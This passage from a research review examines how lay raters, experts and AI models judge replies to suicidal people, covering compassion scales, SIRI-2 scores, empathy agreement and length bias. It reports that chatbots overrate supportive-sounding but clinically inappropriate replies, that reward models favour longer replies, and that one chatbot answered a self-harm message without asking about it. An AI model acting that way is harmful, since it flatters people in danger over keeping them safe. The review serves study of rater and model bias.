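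A simpler explanation is that the researchers asked laypeople to imagine advising a friend and professionals to imagine addressing a patient. Most people would be more effusive with a friend, whatever their training. In one sample reply, a layperson ends by telling the victim that they are loved, which few clinicians would write to a patient. To test the effect of professional norms, the researchers would have needed to give both groups the same relationship to the victim.

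The human raters also saw only 18 replies from each group. When the researchers had GPT-4o score all 1,252 human replies, the professionals again scored slightly lower on validation (2.44 against 2.60), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. GPT-4o cannot replace a human reader, but its scores suggest that any real gap is small.

Another result from the same study may matter more for crisis work. The professionals recommended acting on the problem more often than the laypeople, yet raters gave the two groups almost the same score for encouraging action, 3.61 and 3.67. Raters also found the professionals' replies less helpful overall, scoring them 2.64 out of 5 against 3.03 for the laypeople's. It seems people can give more active advice without getting credit for it, even when raters score encouragement of action directly. If this carries over to crisis replies, adding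 a safety item to a compassion scale might not be enough to make outside raters notice good safety work.

The result may well not apply to crisis lines, since the study did not look at crisis work. The raters also imagined being the victim, so they were not quite outside raters.

### The missing experiment

A brief search of preprints and the medical literature found no experiment that adds or removes a direct question or a safety-planning step in a reply and then has outsiders rate the result. Two studies come close in different ways.

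*Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping* reports a nationally representative survey of Australian adults. The researchers randomly gave each respondent one of six descriptions of a person in severe distress, which varied the person's gender and how openly they spoke of suicide. Respondents then rated how likely they were to take 13 actions, some of which were forms of risk assessment. The survey did not ask how they would judge someone else who took those actions.

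In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants ranked six ways a chatbot might respond to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to go through with it. Three responses engaged with the user, and three offered crisis resources or a handover to a human. The most popular response acknowledged what the user had said and then gave standard crisis resources. It ranked above giving the resources immediately, so a little warmth helped, but including the resources evidently did not put participants off. Participants disagreed sharply about connecting the user to a human at once, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent last.

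The researchers also calculated how much each participant preferred the resource and handover responses to the engaging ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. So the people most like ordinary outside raters had the strongest preference for the resource and handover responses. This counts against the assumption that bystanders dislike everything in a crisis-line protocol. But Varadarajan and colleagues asked which responses people preferred, not which seemed most compassionate. Giving someone a phone number is also very different from asking whether they want to die.

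A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a dozen or more messages, some that state suicidal thoughts, some that only hint at them and some that do neither. Crisis workers and chatbots would write replies without a direct question, and the researchers would then prepare five versions of each:

- the original reply
- the reply with a direct question about suicide
- the reply with an ordinary question of the same length, such as how long the person has felt this way
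- the reply with a comforting sentence of the same length
- the reply with a safety-planning step of the same length, such as asking who could stay with the person tonight

Comparing ratings of the direct question about suicide with ratings of the ordinary question would show whether raters object to the subject or just to questions. A comparison with the comforting sentence would show how much a worker's compassion score drops when they ask about suicide instead of offering comfort. The original reply alone would be a poor control because every other version is longer.

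Each rater should see only one version of each reply, so that the change is not obvious, and should not know whether a human or a chatbot wrote it. Raters could use the Toronto statements and then answer a separate question about whether the reply would help keep the person safe. A second group should choose between pairs of versions, because reward models usually learn from such choices.

The required sample sizes are manageable. The researchers would need about 390 independent ratings of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of a fifth of a standard deviation, as small as the one in the harassment study. Detecting a 55 to 45 split between paired versions would take roughly 780 choices. Both figures would rise if the same people rated many replies. The study would also need many different writers, which the Toronto comparison lacked.

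It would help to test several wordings of the direct question about suicide. If raters mark down a bare question but not one that first explains why the worker is asking, crisis lines and developers could fix the problem by changing the wording. It would be more troubling if raters marked the question down however kindly the worker asked it. Raters might also object only when the message contains no hint of suicide, in which case they would be disagreeing with the Lifeline's rule that workers ask everyone.

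Half of the raters could also read the person's answer before scoring the reply. The question looks very different if a woman answers that she has been saving up her tablets. The gap in scores between the two groups would show how much of any penalty comes from stopping the conversation after one message.

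## Do untrained raters judge crisis replies differently from experts?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but researchers have spent decades asking people with and without crisis training to rate replies to suicidal remarks. Many of them used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory or its 1997 revision, the SIRI-2. On this test, untrained people's ratings usually fall further from those of suicide experts than trained people's do. The total score doesn't show the direction of an error, so it is harder to tell whether untrained people err by preferring warmth to safety.

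### How the SIRI-2 works

Each item is a remark by someone in distress, followed by two replies that a helper might give. The test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). A panel of suicide experts rated the same replies when the test was revised, and the score for each reply is the distance between the test-taker's rating and the panel's average. The total is the sum of these distances for 48 replies to 24 remarks, and a lower total is better.

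The original inventory gave a point whenever someone rated the better reply above the worse one. Cotton and Range (1992), in *Reliability and Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, noted that scores in some studies had bunched near the maximum and suggested changing the format. The revision, by Robert Neimeyer and Bonnelle, kept the remarks and replies but introduced the distances. It gives steady results. Totals from two sittings two weeks apart correlated at 0.92, according to Wheatley (2000) in *College Students' Responses to Suicidal Communications*.

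*Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one item with the panel's ratings. In it, a person says that their thoughts have been so terrible that they could never tell anybody. Helper A replies that the person can tell A, who is a professional trained to be objective. Helper B replies that some of these ideas must seem so frightening that the person imagines others would be shocked. The experts' average rating was −2.14 for A and +2.14 for B. The table shows how five invented raters would score on this item.

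| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Distance for A | Distance for B | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the panel | −2 | +2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Agrees, but more emphatically | −3 | +3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.72 |
| Too generous to A | 0 | +2 | 2.14 | 0.14 | 2.28 |
| Too harsh on B | −2 | 0 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 2.28 |
| Prefers A | +2 | +1 | 4.14 | 1.14 | 5.28 |

The third and fourth raters get the same total, although one rates a poor reply too high and the other rates a good reply too low. The total therefore doesn't show which mistake a rater made. The second rater correctly judges which reply is good and which is poor but still scores worse than the first, so a course that led people to give more extreme ratings could worsen their totals even if it taught them well.

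The experts presumably disliked A because it turns the conversation towards the helper's qualifications, while B names the fear and leaves the person room to go on. An outside rater might well prefer A, because "You can tell me" is an invitation and B's long sentence sounds a little like a textbook.

The expert panel was probably small. Seven experts would produce the average of +2.14 and the reported standard deviation of 0.38 if six gave B a +2 and one gave it a +3. So "distance from experts" may measure how far a rater is from the opinions of seven people in the 1990s.

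Each item in the questionnaire, which Wheatley prints in full, pairs a reply meant to help the conversation with one meant to hinder it. Many of the poor replies are brisk or falsely cheerful. One assures a widow in failing health that everything will be all right, and another tells someone who is crying that things can't be all that bad. The better reply usually names what the person seems to feel. An earlier analysis of the original test, summarised on the web page *Suicide Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI)*, grouped its content into drawing out the complaint, exploring suicidality and reflecting negative feelings. Only exploring suicidality is specific to a crisis-line protocol. A rater who cared only about compassion would therefore choose the same reply as the experts on much of the test.

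A few test items contrast a comforting reply with a safer one. In one, the caller's voice is slurred. One helper says the caller sounds tired and suggests sleeping and ringing back in the morning, while the other asks whether the caller has taken anything. Untrained people's ratings of these two replies would be more useful for this question than their total test scores.

### What the published totals show

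*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) collects totals from earlier studies, some of which appear below.

| Group | Country | Before training, or only score | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's-level counsellors | US | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| Front-line health workers | UK | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| School staff | US | 52.9 | 49.9 |
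| College staff | US | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Experienced crisis-line volunteers | Belgium | 47.5 | – |
| Community mental health staff | Belgium | 47.4 | – |
| General practitioners | Belgium | 51.1 | – |
| General practitioners | Italy | 91.1 | – |
| Psychiatrists | Italy | 55.7 | – |

The lowest possible total is 12.9, because the panel's averages are fractions and everyone else has to answer in whole numbers. Someone with no opinion who rated every reply 0 would probably score around 100, judging by the spread of the panel's ratings.

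Experienced volunteers at the Belgian crisis line rated each reply, on average, within about one point of the expert panel's rating. This is a respectable result, but only slightly better than that of Belgian general practitioners. The 40-point gap between Belgian and Italian general practitioners is hard to attribute to skill alone. Translation or medical culture may explain some of it, so comparisons within a single study are safer.

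The most useful comparison comes from Neimeyer and Bonnelle's own validation. Psychology students without suicide training averaged 70.4, while master's-level counsellors averaged 54.7 before their course. This means the students' ratings were further from the experts' than the counsellors' were, by about a third of a point per reply. But the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of suicide, and any of those differences could have contributed to the gap.

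Wheatley's own students did worse. The 158 she tested, aged 18 to 24 and without suicide training, averaged 89.9. She seems to have added up 50 replies instead of 48, which would account for about four points. Even without those points, their ratings were not much closer to the panel's than if they had rated every reply zero.

Before the test, Wheatley told some students to imagine how the suicidal person felt and others to attend objectively to what the person said. A control group got neither instruction. If untrained people rate badly because they don't feel enough for the person, imagining those feelings should have helped. The imagining group averaged 86.8, the objective group 88.6 and the control group 93.6, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Wheatley didn't check whether the instruction had made anyone more empathic, so this is only weak evidence that people need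 more than empathy to tell which replies experts favour.

Members of the public can do better on easier versions of the task. In *The Web-Based Recognise and Respond Gatekeeper Training Program*, Chakouch, Martin and colleagues (2025) gave five of the remarks to 524 Australian adults who had signed up for a short online course. Their average score on the resulting knowledge test was 7.8 out of 10 before training and between 8.1 and 8.5 afterwards, depending on which of two courses they took. They differed from ordinary outside raters in that over a quarter had some earlier suicide prevention training and 43 percent had experienced suicidal thoughts themselves. Still, some people outside the profession can recognise a decent reply.

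Training doesn't reliably bring people closer to the panel either. Over two million people have taken the two-day Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training. *Validation of the Suicide Counseling Skills Inventory* (Coohey et al., 2021) cites several evaluations that found no improvement on either version of the inventory after this training. The school staff in the table improved by only three points. These courses may teach too little, or teach things the test doesn't measure, such as what to do after the person answers.

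The inventory also may not predict how people behave. Neimeyer and Oppenheimer, in *Concurrent and Predictive Validity of the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory*, found that scores on the original version correlated with another test of counselling skills, but neither test correlated with ratings made after a personal interview. This is a serious problem for a crisis line choosing volunteers, but it matters less for judging outside raters, who only have to recognise a good reply.

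### Do the errors lean towards comfort?

The best hint about people comes from *The Ten Most Common Errors of Suicide Interventionists*, in which Neimeyer and Pfeiffer analysed individual answers to the original inventory from 121 medical residents and 94 master's-level counsellors. The common errors included favouring superficial reassurance, assessing suicidal intent inadequately and giving advice.

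These people sometimes chose replies that reassured too much and asked too little, which is roughly the error one would fear from compassion ratings. But most were generally competent at choosing the helpful reply, and all were professionals or in professional training. We can learn from their mistakes which poor replies are tempting, but not whether untrained people find them more tempting. It also isn't obvious that people who prefer replies with advice do so because they find them warm.

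Researchers who still have the questionnaires from untrained groups could answer much of this question without recruiting anyone. They would subtract the panel's rating from each person's rating and keep the plus or minus sign, instead of adding up distances. They could then average the results separately for replies that reassure, reflect a feeling or ask about suicide. If untrained people rated only the reassuring replies higher than the panel did, that would be evidence that they prefer comfort to good practice.

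McBain and colleagues did report whether ratings were higher or lower than the experts', but for AI models. In the summer of 2024, three members of the team separately gave the SIRI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using only the test's original instructions.

| Model | Average difference from experts | Correlation with experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | +0.86 | 0.93 | 45.7 |
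| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.61 | 0.96 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.73 | 0.81 | 54.5 |

All three models rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did. ChatGPT rated 40 of the 48 replies higher than the panel did, Claude 39 and Gemini 36. ChatGPT's ratings differed from the panel's by an average of 0.95 points per reply, counting differences in either direction, and were 0.86 points higher on average once higher and lower ratings offset each other. This means that about 95 percent of ChatGPT's distance from the panel came from rating replies too high. The same calculation gives about 90 percent for Claude and a little over 80 percent for Gemini.

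The high correlations mean that the models still ranked the replies in much the same order as the experts. A model that added 0.8 points to every score would pick the same reply from each pair, so the higher scores would do no harm if a developer used the model to choose between replies in training. They would matter if they went mainly to replies that merely sound kind.

McBain and colleagues didn't break the differences down in that way, but in a later benchmark, all nine commercial models made this kind of error, overrating clinically inappropriate replies that sounded supportive. Their totals ranged from 19.5 (the best) to 84.0, and rewording the instructions could shift a model's total by as much as the gap between trained and untrained people. The best total was close to the lowest possible, so the test may no longer be hard enough for the strongest models. The text of the SIRI-2 has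 also been public for years, so its items may have been in the models' training data.

None of this shows that untrained people make the same mistake. Language models learn from human writing and often from human ratings, so their leniency may come from people, but it could also have another source. The only good test would be to have untrained people rate the replies.

### Experts and crowds on 200 conversations

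Respondents to the SIRI-2 judge whether a reply is appropriate, whereas raters in the Toronto study of ChatGPT and crisis-line responders judged whether it was compassionate. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared expert and lay judgments of empathy, which is much closer to compassion. They used 200 written conversations in which one person describes a difficulty and another tries to help, with 50 from each of four collections. One collection came from mental-health forums on Reddit, but none of the conversations came from a crisis line.

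Each collection had its own questions, 21 in total. Some were about what the reply said, such as whether it gave advice. Others were about its likely effect, such as how much it would make the person feel cared for. Three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the paper, answered every question for the relevant conversations. The researchers compared the specialists' answers with those of language models and crowd workers (outside raters recruited online).

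Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the experts was 0.60. The crowd agreed with the experts only weakly. The results for the separate questions give a median of 0.33, while the article's discussion gives 0.20.

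The comparison between Gemini and the crowd workers wasn't quite fair. Gemini received a written account of how to judge empathic communication, along with three examples that the experts had scored, while most of the crowd workers had little or no training. The comparison therefore partly measures how well Gemini can apply the experts' standard after seeing it.

The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. The two groups also sometimes interpreted the same reply differently. In one collection, Kumar and colleagues found that in 48 percent of the conversations where the experts thought a reply dismissed the person's emotions, at least one crowd worker thought it validated those emotions or demonstrated understanding. For example, one helper remarked that we all wish things were different. The experts thought this dismissed the person's trouble by treating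 it as something everybody goes through. Four crowd workers classified the remark in four different ways, and only one called it dismissive.

Lay raters who mistake a platitude for understanding would be poor guides for a chatbot. These conversations don't test whether raters also mistake agreement with someone's despair for support.

The crowd agreed closely with experts, however, on the question closest to a compassion rating, which was whether a reply in the Reddit collection expressed warmth, compassion, concern or something similar. Agreement was 0.70, higher than between any pair of experts (0.35 to 0.56). The crowd workers for this collection had up to an hour of training, which may have helped. But their agreement with experts was only 0.37 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings. People seem to recognise warm wording fairly easily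 but disagree more about what it achieves. In another collection, agreement between crowd and experts was just 0.14 on how far a reply would make someone feel cared for.

In another published example, a helper asked whether there was anyone in the person's life they could reach out to, which is close to a step in crisis safety planning. The experts called this a weak attempt to explore the person's experience. They found it superficial and thought it pushed the effort of support back onto the person or their friends. The crowd worker gave it the highest possible score for exploration.

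In this single case, with one reply and one crowd worker, it was the empathy specialists who marked down something like a protocol behaviour. Communication experts and suicide experts may want different things from a reply, and an untrained rater can agree with one group while disagreeing with the other.

### Who decides whether a reply is warm?

For one of the four collections, Kumar and colleagues could also compare the crowd's and experts' ratings with those of the people who received the replies. These participants had described a complicated situation in their own lives, read a reply written for them and rated how it made them feel. On six of the nine components, the crowd's ratings were closer to the recipients' ratings than the experts' were. Median agreement with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts.

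The crowd may differ from the experts without being wrong. The questions asked how far a reply would make the person feel understood, accepted or cared for, and the person receiving it is surely the best authority on that. The experts agreed well with one another, but people with the same training can share a standard that doesn't match what a reader feels. Gemini's close agreement with the experts could reflect the same standard. A developer who replaced crowd ratings with expert ratings, or with a model that imitates experts, might get a more consistent measure of warmth that was further from what people experience.

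Kumar and colleagues caution that both the crowd and the people receiving the replies may have given high ratings out of politeness. A weighted kappa counts a difference in overall level as disagreement, so two generous groups can match each other better than either matches a strict one, even if they don't agree about which replies are best. McBain and colleagues' models show that agreement in level and agreement in order can differ greatly, since they gave much higher ratings than the experts but ranked the replies in nearly the same order. Correlating each group's ratings with the recipients' would help to separate shared generosity from shared judgment. The people in this collection were also not known to be in crisis. During a crisis, a question that seems intrusive on an ordinary day might come as a relief, or the reverse.

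Experts have a much stronger claim to be right about safety. A caller who has overdosed on pills may sincerely rate a reply as caring when it tells them to get some sleep. A suicide expert can fully accept that rating and still reject the reply because the helper didn't ask about the pills.

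## Does brevity cost a crisis reply compassion points?

A crisis worker can ask about pills in one line, while a comforting reply may run to several paragraphs. If raters score longer replies higher regardless of content, workers who write briefly will get lower compassion scores even when they write well. This probably happens to some extent. But length can't fully explain why people rate chatbots as more empathic than humans, because chatbots have also been rated higher when their replies were shorter.

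### Is brevity a rule?

Messages in text-based crisis counseling are short. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) studied a year of conversations, starting in November 2013, at a nonprofit offering crisis support by text message. The conversations that texters later rated averaged 42.6 messages of 19.2 words each. In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) give similar figures for Crisis Text Line, an American helpline whose volunteers work entirely by text. In a sample of 100 conversations about grief, volunteers sent 2,695 messages, or about 27 per conversation, with an average length of about 25, presumably in words.

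Brevity on helplines looks more like a custom than a written rule. Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations* sets no word limit. It advises counsellors to match the texter, which means being brief with someone terse and writing more to someone who writes a lot. Vera House's *Web Chat Training Tool*, written for a service that supports people facing abuse, warns against sending too many short messages, because people may judge how much the writer cares by the length. Its example of a good longer message has 39 words. Vera House shares much of its training vocabulary with Crisis Text Line, so its advice may not be independent.

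Several features of these conversations could explain the custom, though the evidence for them is uneven. The lack of a face and a voice, however, is a reason to use more words. In Counseling Today's *Crisis counseling via text* (2021), Ana Reyes, a supervisor at Crisis Text Line, explains that in person she can respond to someone's sadness with her face, but in a text she has to do it with words.

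The need to reply quickly, however, favours shorter messages, because long ones take more time to write. Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, found that texters gave lower ratings to counsellors who fell behind their own pace. The counsellors whom Althoff and colleagues studied were also handling about two conversations at once.

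Turn-taking matters too. CalMHSA's *CalHOPE Connect Chat App Counselor Guidance* (2023), written for a non-crisis service that dealt with the strains of the pandemic, tells counsellors to wait for the person's complete text before answering. Counsellors can follow this rule and still write long replies, but one who has read only two sentences about a stranger's life has little to respond to, and a short message lets the person reply sooner.

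Vera House recommends asking no more than two questions in a row, because a longer run can feel like an interrogation. It makes an exception when the worker needs specific information, which a risk assessment collects. Workers can soften a run of questions by acknowledging each answer before asking the next, but this makes their replies longer. Reyes gives an example of a direct question that first thanks the texter for describing their stress and explains that the counsellor wants to make sure they are safe. The whole message is 34 words long, so a kind question about suicide isn't especially brief.

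Plausibly, people in acute distress can't take in much text. That would be the best reason for brevity, but neither Crisis Text Line nor Vera House gives it, and the nearest evidence concerns the length of whole chats. In *An Empirical Investigation of Factors Affecting Perceived Quality and Well-Being of Children*, a study of 673 chats at a Dutch child helpline, van Dolen and Weinberg (2019) found that children who wanted emotional support felt worse after longer chats. They had suggested beforehand that long chats might overtax children's concentration. But children who feel worse may also need to talk for longer, so the finding doesn't show how much text a distressed person can absorb.

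### How length affects ratings

Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to score longer replies higher whatever they contain. A longer reply has more chances to include something the rater likes. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out in their study of chatbots' empathic formula that readers may also take length as a sign of effort or concern. A longer reply that shows a better understanding of the person deserves a higher score, so scoring it higher isn't bias.

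Early comparisons of chatbots with people often used answers of very different lengths. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers and colleagues, 2023) used 195 medical questions from a Reddit forum. The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. Health professionals rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the doctors'. The doctors' longer answers did better than their short ones but still trailed ChatGPT's, so length seemed to explain only part of the gap. A later mental health study by Scholich and colleagues had a similar imbalance, with therapists writing an average of 393 words and chatbots 1,415.

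Reward models can learn the same preference. If people choose the longer of two replies a little more often than not, a model trained to predict their choices can do fairly well just by favouring length, and a chatbot trained on its scores will write more. In the three settings Singhal and colleagues tested in *A Long Way to Go*, also from 2023, much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer replies. When they rewarded length alone, without the reward model, the chatbot still made most of the gains that ordinary training had produced.

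Researchers can control for length in several ways, all imperfect. They can ask a chatbot to stay within a word limit, though it may not comply. They can also adjust for length statistically, by estimating how raters would have judged the replies if they had been equally long. AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares chatbots' answers, has included such an adjustment since 2024, which brought its rankings closer to those based on users' votes. In the harassment study by Bergner and colleagues, the chatbots' advantage held after adjustment for word count, but those particular ratings came from GPT-4o, not people.

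Statistical adjustment for length works poorly when one group writes 50 words and the other 200, because few replies are similar enough in length to compare. It can also overcorrect by taking away credit a writer earned when they needed three sentences to show that they had understood somebody.

A cleaner method is to write two versions of the same reply that differ only in length. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length and four other features, including flattery and vagueness. Across the five, models trained to predict human preferences chose the version with more of the feature over 60 percent of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 39 percent of cases. Further training on corrective examples reduced that to about 33 percent. A developer who trained a model on compassion ratings would still need to check how length affected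 the scores.

### Shorter replies that still won

Gueorguieva and colleagues provide the most useful test of whether length explains the AI advantage in empathy, although that wasn't the purpose of their study. Through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, they recruited 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field. They asked these writers to answer Reddit posts as if they were a close friend of the poster, and told them that length did not matter. They asked three chatbots to answer as a peer supporter in 100 to 150 words. Five hundred raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

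The last column of the table shows the average number of tactics, such as validating a feeling or giving advice, divided by the average number of words.

| Writer | Average words | Empathy rating | Tactics per reply | Tactics per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a psychology background | 234 | 3.71 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 4.18 | 15.9 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 4.14 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
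| Qwen 2.5 | 166 | 4.20 | 10.9 | 6.6 |

The chatbots' higher compassion ratings were not due to the length of their replies. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the word limit, and its replies were as long as the human ones on average but rated 0.47 points higher. Llama's replies were 87 words shorter than the human ones and still rated 0.43 points higher. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were much longer than Llama's but scored only 0.04 points higher.

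The raters may have liked that all three chatbots used more tactics per 100 words than the human writers did. However, the researchers counted several pieces of advice in a row as a single tactic, so the figure partly measures how often a writer switched between kinds of statement. A person who spends a paragraph on one thoughtful suggestion gets a low count.

This evidence has two limits. The human replies varied widely in length, and the study doesn't report whether the longer ones received higher ratings. More importantly for crisis work, every group wrote at length. Even Llama's average reply was as long as seven or eight messages in the conversations that Althoff and colleagues studied. The study can't rule out that length may stop mattering once a reply reaches a hundred words or so, while a 20-word message still seems too short.

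### What the template contains

The chatbots also used their tactics in much the same order each time. A reply usually opens with paraphrase, validation and advice, sometimes after a personal reaction such as being sorry to hear the news. It then alternates between various kinds of reassurance and further advice, with more paraphrasing to connect the advice to the person's situation.

Gueorguieva and colleagues wrote this sequence as a template that a computer can search for. The full template fitted between 83 and 90 percent of the chatbots' replies but only 40 percent of the human ones. In the chatbot replies that it fitted, the template accounted for an average of 85 to 92 percent of the tactics, depending on the model.

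Because the researchers had developed the template on these same replies, they tested it on new ones. They had newer versions of the three chatbots answer 1,000 other Reddit posts, then compared those replies with the most popular comment of at least 100 words under each post. The template fitted 60 to 83 percent of the chatbots' replies, depending on the model, and about 6 percent of the comments. The commenters were much more likely to talk about themselves, and 68 percent of their comments included a personal experience.

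The exact percentages in this second study are less reliable, because a language model labelled the replies and was noticeably worse at spotting validation than advice. Nobody rated these replies for empathy, so it remains a hypothesis that the template is what raters like. A fairly easy test would be to check, in the first study's data, whether the 40 percent of human replies that fitted the template received higher ratings than the rest.

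The template uses seven of the ten tactics and leaves out asking questions, offering personal help and sharing one's own experience. In one published example, a person writes that rage over a video game is leading to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo replies with sympathy and six numbered suggestions, from breathing exercises to seeing a therapist, but asks nothing about the self-harm. A crisis worker could answer in a tenth of the space and find out whether the person was in danger. If raters do reward the template, the worker would lose points for leaving out most of it rather than for being brief.

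### Padding, acknowledgement or burden

Extra words can have different effects in a reply. Suppose a student texts that she has failed her exams and hasn't told her parents. A counsellor might add, "This is a really difficult time for you and your feelings matter," which is padding because it would suit almost anyone. "You've had this on your own, without the people you'd normally tell" is also twelve words long, but it acknowledges something particular about her situation. Either sentence could be a burden if she is crying on a bus and just wants somebody to answer.

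The best evidence that longer replies can leave room for acknowledgement comes from Althoff and colleagues. After each conversation, the service asked texters whether they felt better, the same or worse. From 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, the researchers compared the 40 whose texters most often felt better with the 40 whose texters least often did. To make the comparison fairer, they compared the two groups' replies to nearly identical opening messages. Lengths are given in tokens, which are roughly words.

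| Reply to a similar opening message | More successful counsellors | Less successful counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the reply | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Checks that they have understood | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Checks for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Uses softening words such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Average length of the texter's next message | 20.4 | 18.8 |

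The more successful counsellors wrote about a third more than the less successful ones, and their replies were less formulaic. They were also more likely to do things a crisis line would want, such as checking for suicidal thoughts, so in these conversations longer replies went together with a behaviour that protocol calls for.

The study doesn't show that writing more made anyone feel better, though. Texters rated only 19 percent of conversations, and the more successful counsellors also received slightly longer opening messages, so the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. When the researchers tried to predict the outcome of single conversations, message length raised accuracy only from 0.590 to 0.596, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference in length was also only between 12 words and 16, so these figures don't suggest that a texter would be better off with 150.

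Evidence that long replies are a burden is more mixed. Buda and colleagues modelled 50,000 Crisis Text Line conversations from 2017 to 2023 in which texters had said whether they believed their counsellor was genuinely concerned for them. The odds of a favourable answer were 17 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in the counsellor's total words, but 23 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in how much the counsellor outwrote the texter from turn to turn. Texters seemed to like counsellors who wrote a lot overall, as long as each reply wasn't much longer than the texter's own message.

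If outwriting someone really does make a reply seem less genuine, a chatbot that answers a 20-word text with 150 words would put texters off, even if an outside rater admired the reply. But the association may run the other way. Althoff and colleagues found that people who described their situation in only a few words were less likely to feel better afterwards, and that counsellors wrote proportionally more to them. A texter who is barely engaged might produce both a lopsided conversation and a poor rating. People who feel cared for may also stay longer, which would increase the counsellor's total words.

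Among 383 children who wanted emotional support from the Dutch child helpline, those whose counsellor typed a larger share of the words rated the chat lower and felt worse afterwards. Among the 290 who wanted practical help, a larger share from the counsellor went with higher ratings for quality. Van Dolen and Weinberg count suicidal children among those who need emotional support, so for these children the results favour a counsellor who types a smaller share of the words. But a counsellor's share of the words is not the same as the length of each message, and the children studied were mostly girls in their early or middle teens, chatting in 2010 and 2011.

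Researchers would need different data to tell the three possibilities apart. To test for padding, they could show raters the reply to the student with either of the twelve-word sentences added. Raters would be rewarding length if the generic sentence raised the compassion score as much as the specific one, and acknowledgement if only the specific one raised it. Gueorguieva and colleagues already have ratings, word counts and labelled tactics for 593 replies, so they could at least check whether longer replies by the same kind of writer score higher when the number of tactics is the same.

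Outside raters can't show whether a reply is a burden, because they aren't in distress and researchers pay them to read it. A text helpline could compare how often texters answer a direct question at the end of a short message with how often they answer one at the end of a long message. Since counsellors choose their own wording, a fair test would randomly vary the length of a routine message, such as the greeting, and count how many people continue the conversation.

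### One message out of twenty-seven

Most comparisons of empathy ask raters to judge one reply. In a crisis chat, a worker spreads care over many messages, and few of them would look impressive alone. Imagine a woman who texts that she can't sleep since her husband left. Over the next quarter of an hour, the worker's messages to her include these five:

| Worker's message | Words | What it does |
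|---|---|---|
| "That sounds so lonely. I'm glad you texted." | 8 | Expresses empathy |
| "What are the nights like?" | 5 | Asks for more of her story |
| "So it's the quiet, when the kids are asleep, that's hardest." | 11 | Paraphrases |
| "When nights get that bad, some people think about suicide. Have you?" | 12 | Asks directly about suicide and shows concern |
| "Thank you for telling me. Let's work out tonight together." | 10 | Shares in the outcome |

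Together the messages have 46 words and do much of what the Toronto team's responsiveness scale covers. A rater who saw only the fourth message, which has twelve words, might find it abrupt. It reads differently to the woman, who has already received sympathy, answered a question about her nights and seen that the worker understood her answer.

Averaging ratings of each message wouldn't solve this. Suppose a strict rater gives each message 5 for the one thing it does best and 1 for each of the other four. Every quality in the table then averages 1.8 out of 5, although the same rater might give the whole conversation 5 for each quality. A chatbot that expresses empathy, paraphrases and offers help in a single reply would score far higher, because the rater sees only that reply.

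It isn't clear how much this affected the comparison of ChatGPT with volunteer crisis-line responders in Toronto, since the responders' replies weren't excerpts from longer exchanges. The problem would be much worse if a developer took single messages from real crisis chats and asked raters to compare them with a chatbot's.

Raters could judge whole conversations instead. Conversation length varies between services, so the researchers would have to choose the conversations carefully. *Who Seeks Help from Live Chat Services?* reports that clinicians at a national service for young people sent about 14 messages in 53 minutes in first chats, roughly half as many as the volunteers in the Crisis Text Line sample. Raters might also show a new form of length bias by judging conversations with more messages as more caring. At 25 words each, the 27 messages of a typical Crisis Text Line volunteer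 add up to about 680 words, three to five times as many as the chatbots wrote in the templatic study. A fair test would have the chatbot carry on the same conversation, message by message, and compare it with the human responder when both had written about the same amount.

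## Can outside raters tell validation from harmful agreement?

People in a suicidal crisis may say "everyone would be better off without me." This expresses a feeling of being a burden and also claims that other people would be happier if the speaker were gone. A crisis worker can validate the feeling without endorsing the claim, but may score lower for doing so on the Toronto responsiveness scale, which rewards agreement. Raters could partly correct for this by marking down harmful agreement, but they often seem to miss it.

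### Three replies to one sentence

Suppose the sentence comes from a man who has been out of work for a year and lives with his wife and two children. One reply validates his feeling and goes no further:

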